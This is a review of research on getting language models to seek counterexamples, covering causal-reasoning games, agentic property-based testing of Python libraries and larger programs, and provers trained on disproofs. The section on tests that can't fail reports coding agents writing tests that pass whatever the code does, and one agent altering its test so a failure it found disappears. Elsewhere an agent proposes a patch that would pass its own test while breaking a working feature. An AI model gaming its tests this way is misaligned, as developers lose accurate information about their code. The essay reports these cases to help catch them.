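Next, Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to the Blicket task, which developmental psychologists designed to study how children reason about causes. The task has a machine and four or eight objects, two or three of which are "blickets". Depending on the hidden rule, the machine turns on when it holds at least one blicket, all of them, or exactly one. The model has to identify both the blickets and the rule. As in the number game, it alternates between guessing and testing for 45 rounds.

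Suppose a model guesses that objects 0 and 1 must both be on the machine to turn it on. Putting both on the machine is a compatible test, because the guess predicts that the machine will turn on. Putting on object 0 alone is an incompatible test, and it refutes the guess if the machine turns on.

| Model | No prompt (%) | Opposites prompt (%) | Trained on the number game, no prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
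| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 40 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57 | 86 | 77 |

Each figure is the share of 192 games won, and the trained models are those that learned from their own prompted tests. The 32B model's gain of 20 points is highly significant. Its ratio also rose from 0.54 to 0.88, though the prompt raised it further, to 1.31. The 8B model gained 2 points from training on its own prompted tests and 6 points from training on the 32B model's, but either gain could easily be chance.

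This training did not include the Blicket task, so the larger model learned something more general than facts about number triples. But the two games have the same structure, including the number of rounds, and again there is no 32B model trained on unprompted tests for comparison. Adding the prompt to the trained 32B model brought it to 85%, about what the prompt achieved alone, so training seems to add nothing here when someone can write a suitable prompt.

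### A second chance at mathematics problems

The transfer test furthest from the training tasks used two sets of hard competition problems, AIME 2025 and Beyond AIME. If the model's answer was wrong, the program marked it wrong and prompted the model to review its work and try again, up to five times. Each score is the share of problems solved by the last attempt.

| Model | AIME 2025, before training | After | Beyond AIME, before training | After |
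|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Only the 8B model's gains are statistically significant. On AIME 2025, which has just 30 problems, the 8B model went from solving 10 to solving 18. The reported *p*-value of 0.0386 implies that the trained model solved 10 problems the original had missed and missed 2 the original had solved. The 32B model gained 2 problems.

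The 8B model's starting score of 33% after six attempts is strangely low, which suggests that something in the setup held it back. In its developer's tests, reported in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the same model averaged 67.3% on these 30 problems in a single attempt with reasoning on, and 20.9% with it off. Even after training, the model scored below that 67.3%.

The length limit is one possible explanation. The Qwen team allowed up to 38,912 tokens for these problems, while Jhaveri and colleagues allowed about 16,000 per turn in the number game. If a similar limit applied here, the original model may often have run out of tokens, and training on the short reasoning needed for number triples could have helped it finish. This is a guess, but a rerun with a higher limit would show whether it is right.

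The program also gives the model the most important information, that its answer is wrong, so the model only has to find a different one. A model in the habit of trying to disprove its own claims would look for mistakes in an answer it believed was right. Training might have made the model more willing to change its answer without making it more likely to doubt its own answers.

Results on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems, bear more directly on that question because the model gets one attempt and no feedback. After the models trained on their own prompted tests, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 89.9%, and the 32B model's rose from 93.0% to 93.2%. Jhaveri and colleagues included GSM8K to check that training hadn't damaged other abilities, and by that standard the harm was small. But the results don't show that the models had begun to catch more of their own mistakes.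 They had little room to improve on such easy problems, so a harder set would be a better test.

### How general the habit is

The training instilled a habit in a limited sense. Without being told to, the models ran more tests that should fail if their current guess was right, and the larger one did so in an unfamiliar game. However, both games require a test on every other turn, so the models learned which test to choose but never had to decide whether to test at all. Someone who asks for a proof or a bug fix usually doesn't require the model to run tests along the way.

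The experiments also didn't measure how often the models rejected correct answers. In the mathematics trial, the program challenged only wrong answers, so the results don't show whether training made the models more likely to abandon correct ones. An experiment could measure this by telling the models that some correct answers were wrong, or by asking them to prove both true and false theorems.

The fine-tuning results come from one research group and one family of models, and no other group appears to have repeated them. The results of Bertolazzi and colleagues' word game support the link between negative tests and winning, but their study involved no training. Jhaveri and colleagues say the effect still needs testing in debugging, scientific discovery and tool use.

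Better tests may not be enough in scientific work. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) describes AI agents that experiment on a simulated network of interacting parts, diagnose a hidden fault and design a treatment. The agents could often repair a network without being able to explain what was wrong with it. In some cases they had obtained the evidence that identified the cause, but their conclusions did not reflect it. Fine-tuning on testing turns alone, as in the number game, gives a model no direct practice at drawing conclusions from the evidence it has gathered.

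## Having coding agents write and run property-based tests

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files. It can write a property-based test and run it to search for counterexamples, instead of relying on reasoning alone. This takes no training, and the agent comes up with the properties, which is the part programmers find hardest. It can still choose a wrong property, generate the wrong inputs or misread the result.

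### The procedure

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) introduces a long prompt that directs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find bugs. Other researchers call the resulting agent Agentic-PBT. The user names a Python file, module or function, and the agent follows six steps.

1. It works out what kind of target it has.
2. It reads the source code, the documentation and other code that calls the target.
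3. It lists properties that the code claims to have, for example that decoding an encoded value gives back the original. It may not use properties that merely seem plausible.
4. It writes a Hypothesis test for each of the most promising properties, with a generator for the inputs that the code expects.
5. It runs the tests. If one fails, the agent checks that the failure is repeatable, that a real caller could supply the input, that the code really claims the property, and that users would care. If it decides that the failure is a false alarm, it revises the test. If a test passes, it checks that the test isn't trivial.
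6. It reports each remaining failure with the input, a short script that reproduces it and, where possible, a patch.

*A Claude Code command for Hypothesis*, written by the library's developers, follows one bug through these steps. NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work, has a function called wald that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. The agent read in the documentation that the mean and scale must both be positive, and it recalled from general knowledge that every number drawn should be positive too. It listed five properties, including this one and that no result is infinite or undefined. It then wrote a generator for positive means and scales, and the test failed. In the report that Maaz and colleagues reproduce, the failing input is a mean of 100 million and a scale of about 1.1.

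The bug came from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error, and that error can be negative. The agent's report suggested replacing negative results with zero or drawing a new sample. Replacing them with zero would have passed the report's test, which required only that no result be negative, but the calculation would have stayed inaccurate. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues rejected this fix and rewrote the formula, as they explain in their blog post *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*. NumPy's maintainers found that the new formula had nearly ten orders of magnitude less relative error, and they merged it.

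### How many reports were right

The agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, examined 933 modules in 100 Python packages and produced 984 bug reports, at $5.56 each. To estimate how many were right, Maaz and colleagues had Opus 4.1 score all the reports and drew 50 at random from the top 80% by score. Two of the researchers judged each one. They decided that 28 were real bugs and that 16 of those were worth reporting. Before discussing the cases, the two judges agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It is hard to tell a bug from an odd but deliberate choice without knowing the package well.

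The estimated cost of $9.93 per real bug assumes that 56% of all 984 reports were right, but the sample used to get that rate left out the lowest-scoring fifth of reports. If none of those were right, the cost would be about $12. Neither figure includes the reviewers' time. In a later phase of the project, human experts spent an average of an hour on each bug, and at that rate checking a report costs far more than producing it.

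Ranking the reports reduces this work. After the first review, the team wrote a better scoring guide and had Opus 4.1 apply it. Of the 21 reports with the top score, 18 were real bugs. But a developer who reads only those 21 will miss most of the real bugs, which are in the other 963 reports.

### Recall on planted bugs

Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 100 problems built from 40 Python libraries, because reports on real packages can't show how many bugs an agent missed. The libraries' own tests still pass with these bugs, which ordinary random inputs seldom trigger. The agent has access to the documentation. A test counts as finding a bug only if it fails on the faulty library and passes once that bug is removed, so false alarms don't count.

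*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the problems with two prompts. The open prompt is a request for a test that fails on the current library, with no mention of property-based testing. The other requires Hypothesis, lists useful kinds of property and sets a target of at least five tests based on the documentation. With the second prompt, the models found between 42% and 83% of the bugs. Compared with the open prompt, results ranged from 8 percentage points lower for Grok 4.1 Fast to 42 points higher for Claude Opus 4.8. The newer Claude Opus 5 found 88% and 85% of the bugs with two other procedures.

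With the open prompt, no agent in any run used Hypothesis, although the instructions included looking for properties that hold for all valid inputs. The agents may have avoided it because they would have had to install it first. But agents can also ignore help that is already available. Shukla and colleagues gave their agent a plugin with guidance on property-based testing and told it to consult the plugin as needed. The agent never consulted it, but still wrote property-based tests because its prompt required them.

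### Why Opus 4.8 stopped after one bug

With the open prompt, Opus 4.8 found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but found all of them in only 12%. It typically wrote two test functions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically wrote eight. To find out what made the difference, Jing and colleagues wrote an intermediate prompt that requires Hypothesis and tells the model to cover the documentation instead of hunting for one bug, but leaves out the list of property kinds, the target of five tests and the step-by-step template. The table shows the percentage of bugs found.

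| Model | Open prompt | Intermediate prompt | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5 | 71.3 | 78.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.0 | 79.3 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.1 | 49.6 | 60.9 |

Opus 4.8 got its whole gain from the intermediate prompt, so it could already write good property-based tests. Qwen 3.6 Plus also benefited from the list and template. DeepSeek's score dropped with the intermediate prompt because it produced no test file in 22% of those runs. On problems where it always produced one, its score rose from 59% to 62% and then 71%.

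Opus 4.8 may have just followed the main instruction in the open prompt, which is to write "a test" that fails. One failing test satisfies that. But a note at the end says that there may be more than one issue and adds "Try to cover as many as possible." Opus gave this note little weight, while Sonnet had the same instructions and wrote more tests. So following the main instruction explains part of the result, and a weaker inclination to keep looking probably explains the rest. The intermediate prompt can't separate these two explanations, because it both changes the goal and introduces Hypothesis. Jing and colleagues think the new goal mattered more than Hypothesis. They could check by asking for every bug without mentioning Hypothesis.

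The result is weak evidence about whether the model habitually tries to disprove claims. Even in the open prompt, the model is told that the library may be faulty and asked for a failing test, so the result doesn't show whether it would look for one unprompted. Opus also needed only one failing test to disprove the claim that the library behaves as documented, so stopping there was reasonable if the goal was disproof, though not if the goal was to list the library's bugs.

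Small score differences between prompts shouldn't carry much weight here. When Jing and colleagues reworded the open prompt, Sonnet's score fell from 77% to 65% with one version and rose slightly with another.

### Compilers, databases and other programs

Naziri and colleagues tried Agentic-PBT with Opus 5 on ten widely used programs, two each from five fields: compilers, databases, system software, deep learning libraries and engines that serve language models. Six of the programs, from three of the fields, take text in their own language, such as a database query or a C program. For each of these three fields, the researchers spent about half an hour on code that runs the programs and returns their output. The agent wrote the properties, generators and oracles.

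One of the programs, cronie, runs jobs at scheduled times. According to its manual, a schedule with "*/2" in the day-of-week field covers every second day from Sunday, so it includes Tuesday but not Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python version of the manual's rules, generated random schedules and compared the times from its version with cronie's. For this schedule, cronie also listed midnight on a Monday. Nothing crashed, so only someone who knew the rule could tell that the Monday time was wrong.

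The team filed 180 reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs, all after the training cutoff of the model that found them, so the model could not have learned about them in training. Of the rest, maintainers confirmed 65, rejected 3 and had not yet answered 68. The duplicates are good evidence that the agent finds bugs people run into, though they save maintainers no work.

Fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and usually watch for crashes, did better than Agentic-PBT in some respects. Over 12 hours, Agentic-PBT's tests reached 73% to 79% as many branches in the compilers as the fuzzer MetaMut did, and 85% as many in the database PostgreSQL as the fuzzer SQLancer did. MetaMut also found 23 compiler crashes and Agentic-PBT found 4, with none in common. The branch comparison favors the fuzzers because they exercised whole programs, while the tests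 covered 30 features of each. On the deep learning library PyTorch, where every tool tested the same 50 functions, Agentic-PBT covered more code than either of two specialized fuzzers.

But crashes, unhandled errors and hangs made up only 24 of the 180 reported bugs. The other 156 were wrong results, which a tool can detect only by checking them against some description of correct behavior. In a sample of 500 tests, an estimated 78% tested properties that came from documentation. Naziri and colleagues suggest having fuzzers supply the inputs and language models extract properties from the documentation for the fuzzers to check.

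### Where to get the properties

Agentic-PBT takes its properties from the code and its documentation. This suits an established library, whose documentation reflects years of use. But if an agent has just written the program, the comments describe what the agent did, which may not be what the user wanted.

Shukla and colleagues compared the two sources on 25 web applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. One testing agent wrote properties from the requirements before reading the code. The other, adapted from Agentic-PBT, saw only the code. The first found 126 bugs with 566 tests, and the second found 113 with 1,384. Of the 169 distinct bugs, only 70 were found by both agents. Opus 5 wrote the tests and also judged whether their failures were real bugs, without knowing which agent each test came from. A model judging failures from its own tests may be lenient, but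 the researchers checked 25 of the bugs by hand and agreed with Opus 5 on all of them.

The agents found different kinds of bugs. In an application like GitHub, the requirements implied that every accepted change must appear in the project's history. The first agent tested this with several people saving at once, and some accepted changes vanished. The code contained no guarantee about this case, so the second agent had nothing to test. In a shopping site, the second agent noticed that some parts rejected badly formed numbers while others crashed. The requirements didn't cover how to handle such numbers.

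Inconsistencies in code should be resolved by following the requirements. In one chat application, for example, the requirements allowed members to remove other members of equal rank. One part of the code allowed this, but another part reported that it was forbidden. Both agents found the contradiction, but the second proposed forbidding the removal everywhere. Its patch would have made its own test pass but broken a working feature.

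A practitioner should therefore have the agent list properties from the requirements first and then read the code for more. The benefit shrinks when the specification itself describes the code. On Jing and colleagues' planted bugs, where both agents had the libraries' reference documentation, both found 84% of the bugs that either one found.

### Which inputs to generate

A generator is sound if it produces only inputs that the program should handle, and complete if it can produce all of them. When the two conflict, Agentic-PBT's instructions favor soundness, on the grounds that covering 90% of valid inputs is good enough. This reduces false alarms, but the unusual inputs that such a generator leaves out tend to be the ones that trigger bugs.

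Jing and colleagues examined 160 cases in which an agent using the full prompt had missed a bug. In 31% of them, the agent had discarded the inputs that triggered the bug by using assume, a Hypothesis function that filters out inputs that don't meet a condition. For example, one bug occurred only when two values were equal, but the agent's test assumed they were different. In another 31%, the generator's range was wrong. In both groups, the properties were reasonable, but the tests left out the inputs that would have exposed the bugs. Jing and colleagues propose warning agents about this in the prompt, but they haven't tested whether it helps. The Hypothesis developers told their agent not to restrict inputs needlessly, such as by capping the length of lists, but it still sometimes did.

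Discarding inputs can also hide a class of errors. One of the PostgreSQL tests in Naziri and colleagues' study skips any query that the database rejects, so it can never reveal that the database rejects a valid query. It helps to have the agent count the inputs it discards and list a few of them, because a reviewer can often see quickly whether they should have been allowed.

### Tests that can't fail

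An agent can also write a test that passes whatever the program does. In one run that Maaz and colleagues describe, the agent enclosed its whole test in code that catches errors. Python treats a failed check as an error, so this code caught any failed checks too, and the test passed. The agent noticed this when it reviewed the passing test, removed the error-catching code and found a bug.

The same mistake appears in one of the published bug reports. The agent claimed that a date library's Easter function sometimes returns a day other than Sunday. Its test, as printed, catches and ignores every failed check, so it can't have produced the reported failure. A separate script did show the function returning Friday, April 19, 2480, under its Julian setting, but the library's maintainers replied that this was intended. In the script's output, the Orthodox setting gives Sunday, May 5 for the same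 year. These are the same day in the Julian and modern calendars, which will be 16 days apart by then, but Python works out the weekday as if both dates were in the modern calendar. The agent had tested for a property that the function was never meant to have.

Sometimes an agent finds a failure and then changes the test so that the failure no longer occurs. While testing a PyTorch function that rearranges arrays, one agent in the ten-program study reported an error for calls with no dimensions to rearrange. Its final test no longer generated such calls. A developer who kept only the final tests would see them all pass, so developers also need to keep the reports and the excluded inputs.

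Running the tests on a deliberately broken version of the program is a simple way to catch tests that can't fail. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes such a check. The better models on that benchmark wrote fewer but more precise tests, so the number of tests an agent writes is a poor guide to how hard it tried to break the program.

### Who checks the failures, and when to stop

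In the ten-program study, maintainers rejected only 3 of the 112 reports they had ruled on, but this low rate reflects heavy filtering. When Naziri and colleagues classified 30 randomly chosen failures from Agentic-PBT's finished tests, only 9 were real bugs. Before filing any reports, they had another agent discard false alarms and merge duplicates, then read and reproduced each remaining case themselves. They didn't review the discarded cases, so the number of real bugs among them is unknown.

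A lighter process may be enough for developers testing their own projects, because they know what the code is for and can settle questions much faster than an outsider could. If an agent sends reports to other people's projects, someone should read them first so that the maintainers don't have to sort the valid reports from the invalid ones.

Finished tests can keep running for a long time because rerunning them needs no language model and so takes little compute. Naziri and colleagues ran the tests for each feature for an hour. But more inputs help only if the test exercises the right behavior. Jing and colleagues planted a bug that appears on about 70% of inputs when a test merges one two-way dictionary into another. No model found it reliably, because the agents rarely tried that operation.

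A fresh attempt with different instructions can fill such gaps. Sonnet 4.6 reliably found 87% of the planted bugs with the full prompt, and adding the bugs it reliably found with the open prompt raised the total to 95%. It seems reasonable to stop when every documented behavior has a test that can fail and a fresh attempt finds nothing new, rather than when the first set of tests passes.

### Does it improve the code?

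Besides finding bugs, an agent that tests its own work should end up with better programs. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two copies of a model. One writes a program. The other derives five properties from the problem description, discards any that contradict the problem's examples, and tests the program on 64 inputs. If a property fails, the first copy gets the shortest failing input and the property it broke, and tries again, up to five times. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with Claude Sonnet 4.

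| Method | LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | CodeContests (contest problems) | SWE-bench (real software issues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added feedback | 63.1 | 42.1 | 65.5 |
| Self-Debug, a rival feedback method | 72.8 | 49.9 | not reported |
| Property-based feedback | 75.5 | 55.9 | 70.2 |

On the contest problems, the rival method produced most of the same improvement, so much of the gain comes from having any feedback and further attempts. Testing properties added another 3 to 6 points. SWE-bench has no rival method for comparison, so the gain of almost 5 points there is harder to attribute.

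A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the property. After a program failed an example, the model saw either the wrong output next to the right one or the same failure described as a violated property. On hard contest problems, the success rate rose from 28.1% to 32.0% with the outputs and to 36.2% with the property. Short counterexamples also worked better than long ones, so shrinking evidently helps models as well as people. On easy contest problems, the shortest failing input raised the success rate by 13 points and the longest by 9, averaged over three models.

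Ordinary tests that agents write on their own initiative seem to help much less. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 500 real software issues and changed the prompt to encourage or discourage writing new test files. For each of four models, the number of issues solved changed by at most 13, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Without any such prompt, GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2% of the issues and solved 72%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 98% and solved 63%.

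These results are compatible with the gains from property-based feedback, because the agents' test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check them. Printing a value helps an agent understand the program, but it reveals an error only if the agent notices that the value is wrong. In He and colleagues' system, a program checks values against a rule taken from the problem description, and the model has to respond to the counterexample. An agent told only to write more tests can skip both the check and the response.

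## Training provers on statements that may be false

Provers, which are models that write formal proofs, can learn from both proofs and disproofs because Lean checks both equally strictly. Developers first used disproofs to save computing time, not to make their models more critical.

### Searching for a proof and a disproof at once

Few people write mathematics in Lean, so developers get most of their training statements by having a model translate ordinary problems. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo et al., 2024) collected 869,659 problems from online exercises, exams and competitions, translated them into Lean, and kept 712,073 statements after filtering. At least 20% of these translations were still wrong, or more than 140,000 statements. A program that looks only for proofs will use all its allotted attempts on every false statement.

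Xin and colleagues therefore searched in parallel for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation, stopping both searches as soon as Lean accepted either proof. They trained the model on all the accepted proofs, including proofs of negations, then repeated the process with the improved model. The model could now learn from a mistranslated problem by disproving it, instead of wasting attempts trying to prove it. Testing tools such as Nitpick and `plausible` can refute simple statements with less computation, but they can't test many of the statements that a prover can reason about.

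A mistranslation can also make a statement true only because its assumptions are impossible. The assumptions in one translated problem were that tan θ = 2√3 and that every complex number *z* satisfies *z*² = −1, *z*³ = −1 and *z*⁶ = 1. The conclusion was that θ = 5π/3. The assumption about *z* fails when *z* = 1, and anything follows from an impossible assumption. Without it the statement would be false, because tan(5π/3) is −√3. Searching for a disproof can't catch such a statement, since it is technically true, so Xin and colleagues had the model try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone and discarded the statement if the model succeeded.

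A search for a disproof can miss false claims if it negates only the conclusion and keeps the assumptions, as in the notation that Xin and colleagues use. For example, the claim that *x*² > *x* whenever *x* > 0 is true for 2 but false for 1/2. Negating only the conclusion gives *x*² ≤ *x* whenever *x* > 0, which is also false, so neither statement can be proved. The negation of the whole claim is that some positive *x* has *x*² ≤ *x*, and 1/2 proves it. If the program followed the notation literally, it could not disprove claims that fail in only some cases, which require a counterexample.

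Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof learned from disproofs on a much larger scale. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how a translation model turned about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal statements. The translations didn't have to be faithful, because a prover can try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement too. For each attempt, a program randomly chose whether AlphaProof would try to prove or disprove the statement, and training used both successful proofs and successful disproofs. As training went on, the shares of statements proved and disproved grew, and only a fraction remained undecided.

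Hubert and colleagues list the training settings in their supplement. Half of the assignments were to disprove a statement. A search began with a budget of 250 simulated continuations of the proof, and each failure raised the budget for that statement by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000, which takes 27 failures to reach. When the program chose what to try next, it gave undecided statements a weight of 0.1, fully proved ones 0.001 and disproved ones zero. It apparently never returned to a statement after disproving it, so each false statement probably supplied only one or a few disproofs to learn from.

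DeepSeek-Prover proved 46.3% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, with 64 attempts at each, compared with 23.0% for GPT-4. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. These results reflect everything in the models' training, including millions of proofs, so they don't show how much the disproofs helped. They also don't measure skill at refuting statements.

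In both systems, the surrounding program controls when the model attempts a disproof. The model gets practice at refuting statements but never has to judge whether a statement is worth trying to refute. Isabelle's Quickcheck is similar in that it runs automatically, so users don't have to remember to run it. This works well when the program is there, but it gives no reason to expect the model to look for counterexamples without it.

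### Making false statements by dropping a condition

Mistranslations produce false statements only by accident, and many of these statements may be false for uninteresting reasons. *Learning to Disprove* instead describes a way to produce candidate false statements from known theorems.

1. Start with a theorem that has a proof in Lean. The researchers used 321,929 of these, from Lean's main mathematical library and three collections of problems.
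2. Remove any conditions that the proof doesn't use.
3. Drop one of the remaining conditions, and ask for a case that meets the others but violates the conclusion.
4. Have Lean check that the new problem is grammatically correct.

This takes less than a second per theorem on average and produced 575,039 problems. For example, if 0 < *x* and *x* < *y*, then *x*² < *y*². Dropping the condition 0 < *x* makes the claim false, because when *x* = −2 and *y* = 1, *x*² is 4 and *y*² is only 1.

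Some of the weakened claims are still true. For example, the conditions 0 < *x* and *x* < *y* also imply that *x*³ < *y*³, and a proof might use both by multiplying inequalities between positive numbers. But *x*³ < *y*³ follows from *x* < *y* alone, so the claim remains true without 0 < *x*. Removing unused conditions beforehand doesn't prevent this, because a proof can use a condition that the theorem doesn't need.

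Even when a counterexample exists, a small model often fails to find it or to prove in Lean that it works. If only complete successes earn a reward, the model learns nothing from most attempts. The researchers therefore split the reward into 0.8 for a verified counterexample and 0.2 for proving that the dropped condition fails.

The smaller reward makes sense because every counterexample must violate the dropped condition. A counterexample meets all the other conditions, so if it met this one too, the conclusion would follow from the original theorem. The table applies the rule to the claim about squares.

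| *x*, *y* | Is *x* < *y*? | Is *x*² ≥ *y*²? | Does 0 < *x* fail? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | yes | no | no | 0 |
| −1, 2 | yes | no | yes | 0.2 |
| −2, 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| −1, −3 | no | no | yes | 0.2 |

The last row shows how crude the partial reward is. In the paper's example, the smaller target leaves out the remaining conditions, so a pair that doesn't satisfy *x* < *y* would still earn 0.2. The reward can teach the model which condition to violate, but not how to satisfy the others.

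That example also shows how easy it is to prove the wrong thing when trying to disprove a claim. It concerns a sequence of whole numbers in which the given values make term 14 equal to term 13 plus 103. The theorem is that if term 13 isn't 420, then term 14 isn't 523. Without the condition, the claim is that term 14 is never 523, so a counterexample must be a sequence in which term 14 *is* 523. An earlier draft of the paper required a sequence in which term 14 is *not* 523, and gave one with 0 as term 14 as a correct answer, even though such a sequence agrees with the claim. Lean can't catch this kind of error, but the researchers corrected it in the October 2026 version.

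The system uses two small models. Qwen3-8B proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a later 7-billion-parameter model in the DeepSeek-Prover series, writes a Lean proof that the counterexample works. In each of 56 rounds, the models attempted about 10,000 problems, Lean checked the results, and the researchers updated both models using the rewards.

### What the training improved

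To test the split reward, the researchers also trained the models with a reward for verified counterexamples only. The table shows the percentage of about 3,000 held-out problems that the models solved.

| Reward | One attempt | Four attempts | Nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified counterexample only | 43 | 46 | 47 |
| Split between two targets | 49 | 52 | 54 |

With this many problems, a gap of six points is too large to come from the choice of problems, though repeating the training might change it somewhat. An unknown number of the problems have no counterexample, so a perfect score isn't possible, and a score of 49% could mean solving a modest share of the solvable problems or a large one. Progress leveled off about halfway through the data, which suggests to the researchers that many of the generated problems were redundant.

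A harder test used the 1,058 formal problems based on CounterMath, the collection of textbook statements. The trained pair solved 222 on the first attempt. The next best system, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 working alone, solved 127 on the first attempt and 224 with nine attempts. DeepSeek-R1 did best among the general-purpose models, with 61. The models used for comparison date from 2025, and the general-purpose ones were mostly small, so a comparison with current general-purpose models would be much harder.

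To find out which of the two models had improved, the researchers replaced each one with its untrained version. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Model proposing the counterexample | Model writing the proof | Problems kept out of training | Formal CounterMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | untrained | 26.2 | 14.1 |
| trained | untrained | 30.9 | 15.2 |
| untrained | trained | 47.2 | 19.1 |
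| trained | trained | 49.8 | 20.9 |

Most of the gain came from training the model that writes the proofs. Training the model that proposes counterexamples added only 1 to 5 points. Such a small gain is surprising for a method intended to teach models to find counterexamples. The researchers' case studies suggest two reasons for it. The proposing model often got simple calculations wrong, and the proof-writing model often ignored the counterexample it received.

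A proof-writer that ignores the proposal must find its own counterexample. Training may therefore have made it better at finding counterexamples, or only at writing Lean proofs that something exists. One could test this by giving the trained and untrained proof-writers the same correct counterexamples and asking only for the proofs. If the trained model's advantage stayed the same, skill at writing Lean would explain the gain.

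Part of the trained pair's lead over rivals also comes from something other than training. The untrained pair solved about 149 of the formal CounterMath problems (14.1%), while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 alone solved 127. Adding a second model, or the change of prompt that came with it, therefore accounts for roughly 22 of the 95 problems by which the trained pair led. This advantage disappears with nine attempts, where the untrained pair solved about 222 problems (21.0%) and the prover alone solved 224.

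The trained pair can help check formal translations of theorems. The researchers collected 3,000 translations that they describe as unprovable, all of correct theorems. The pair refuted 174 of these translations on the first attempt and 313 within nine attempts, while the best rival refuted 249 within nine. Because the original theorems are correct, each refutation exposes a mistake in the translation.

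The paper doesn't show whether the models became worse at proving true theorems, because all of its tests ask for counterexamples. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants one prover to both prove theorems and find counterexamples. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was built to prove theorems in general, and the new training used only statements that something exists, which could easily weaken its other skills. Measuring any harm would only require running the prover, before and after the new training, on true theorems that weren't among the starting ones.

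The training also can't have taught the models when to doubt a claim. For each problem, the prompt states that some example exists and asks for it, so the models don't see a claim that someone wants proved and never have to choose between proving and disproving it. By the distinction in Norris's test, this trains an ability, and whether it also produces a habit is untested.

### A rule about when to attempt a disproof

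An instruction can let the model choose whether to prove or disprove a statement, without further training. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program that keeps a general-purpose model working on a Lean proof. The model edits a file, and Lean reports errors and unfinished steps after each edit. When the model submits the file, a separate checker compares it with the original statement and can accept either a proof or a disproof. If the checker rejects the file, a second copy of the model summarizes what happened, and the first continues from the file and the summary. One successful attempt took 1,123 of these rounds.

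During such a long attempt, a model has many opportunities to decide that the statement must be false. The instructions warn that it may be, but they allow the model to switch to disproof only if it has a counterexample that it can construct and check in Lean, or a rigorous proof of the negation. The model is not allowed to switch because the proof feels hard or long, because the problem is famous and unsolved, or because it vaguely remembers reading that the claim is false. The prompt calls it a fallacy to reason "I cannot prove it, so it must be false". It explicitly allows the model to test the statement on small cases.

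The instructions also specify the form of a disproof. The preferred form negates the entire statement, with all its variables and conditions inside the negation, so it also works for claims that fail in only some cases.

Lean would reject an unsound disproof anyway, so the rule does more to save time than to keep results correct. In h1, a mistaken belief that a theorem is false can use up hours of work. Proofs in ordinary language have no such automatic check, and on BrokenArXiv, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected some true statements when its prompt allowed disproof.

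The summaries could make this worse, because the model has no memory of earlier rounds and would treat the summary as fact. If the summary described the theorem as false, the model might never return to the proof. The instructions therefore require summaries to present beliefs as beliefs, for example by saying that the model "concluded" the theorem was false but the checker hadn't confirmed it. If the model had switched to disproof on a hunch, the summary must record that this didn't work and must not suggest continuing.

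These instructions are not fully consistent. The model is told that its target may be false, but the copy that writes the summaries is told that every theorem "is meant to be proved". The model is also told never to give up and to treat every target as solvable. The prompts strongly favor proof and treat disproof as an exception that needs justifying. This may be sensible where most statements are true, but it falls short of routinely looking for counterexamples.

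Moalla and colleagues tested their prompts but didn't test this rule separately. On six unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, one attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro with the detailed prompts succeeded more often than six attempts with one-line prompts, with every attempt limited to $150. But the detailed prompts also include explanations of the tools and instructions to persist, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule about disproof. A direct test would be to remove only that rule and count abandoned proofs and successful disproofs.

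Being able to disprove statements at least didn't prevent the system from proving true theorems. With GPT-5.5, h1 proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate math competition. One of the two it missed had a faulty formal statement. After the benchmark's maintainers corrected the statement, seven of eight new attempts succeeded.

### The errors that h1 exposed

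Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 on 236 statements from Formal Conjectures, a collection of research conjectures written in Lean. h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol settled eight of the statements listed as open, all by proof. It also produced short disproofs of several statements, but those statements turned out to be misformalized, so the disproofs didn't refute the intended conjectures.

One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture for smooth four-dimensional spaces, not the three-dimensional version that Grigori Perelman proved. Roughly, it says that such a space must be a sphere if it has the same shape as one, in a loose sense that allows a lot of bending and squashing. Mathematicians normally assume that these spaces are Hausdorff, which means that any two points have neighborhoods that don't overlap. A line with two copies of zero isn't Hausdorff, because every interval around one copy overlaps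 every interval around the other.

The formal statement left out the Hausdorff condition, so it also covered spaces that are homotopy equivalent to the sphere but aren't spheres. Any of these is a counterexample. A mathematician would probably assume the condition without noticing that it was missing, but Lean uses only the stated conditions, so an attempt at disproof can reveal the omission.

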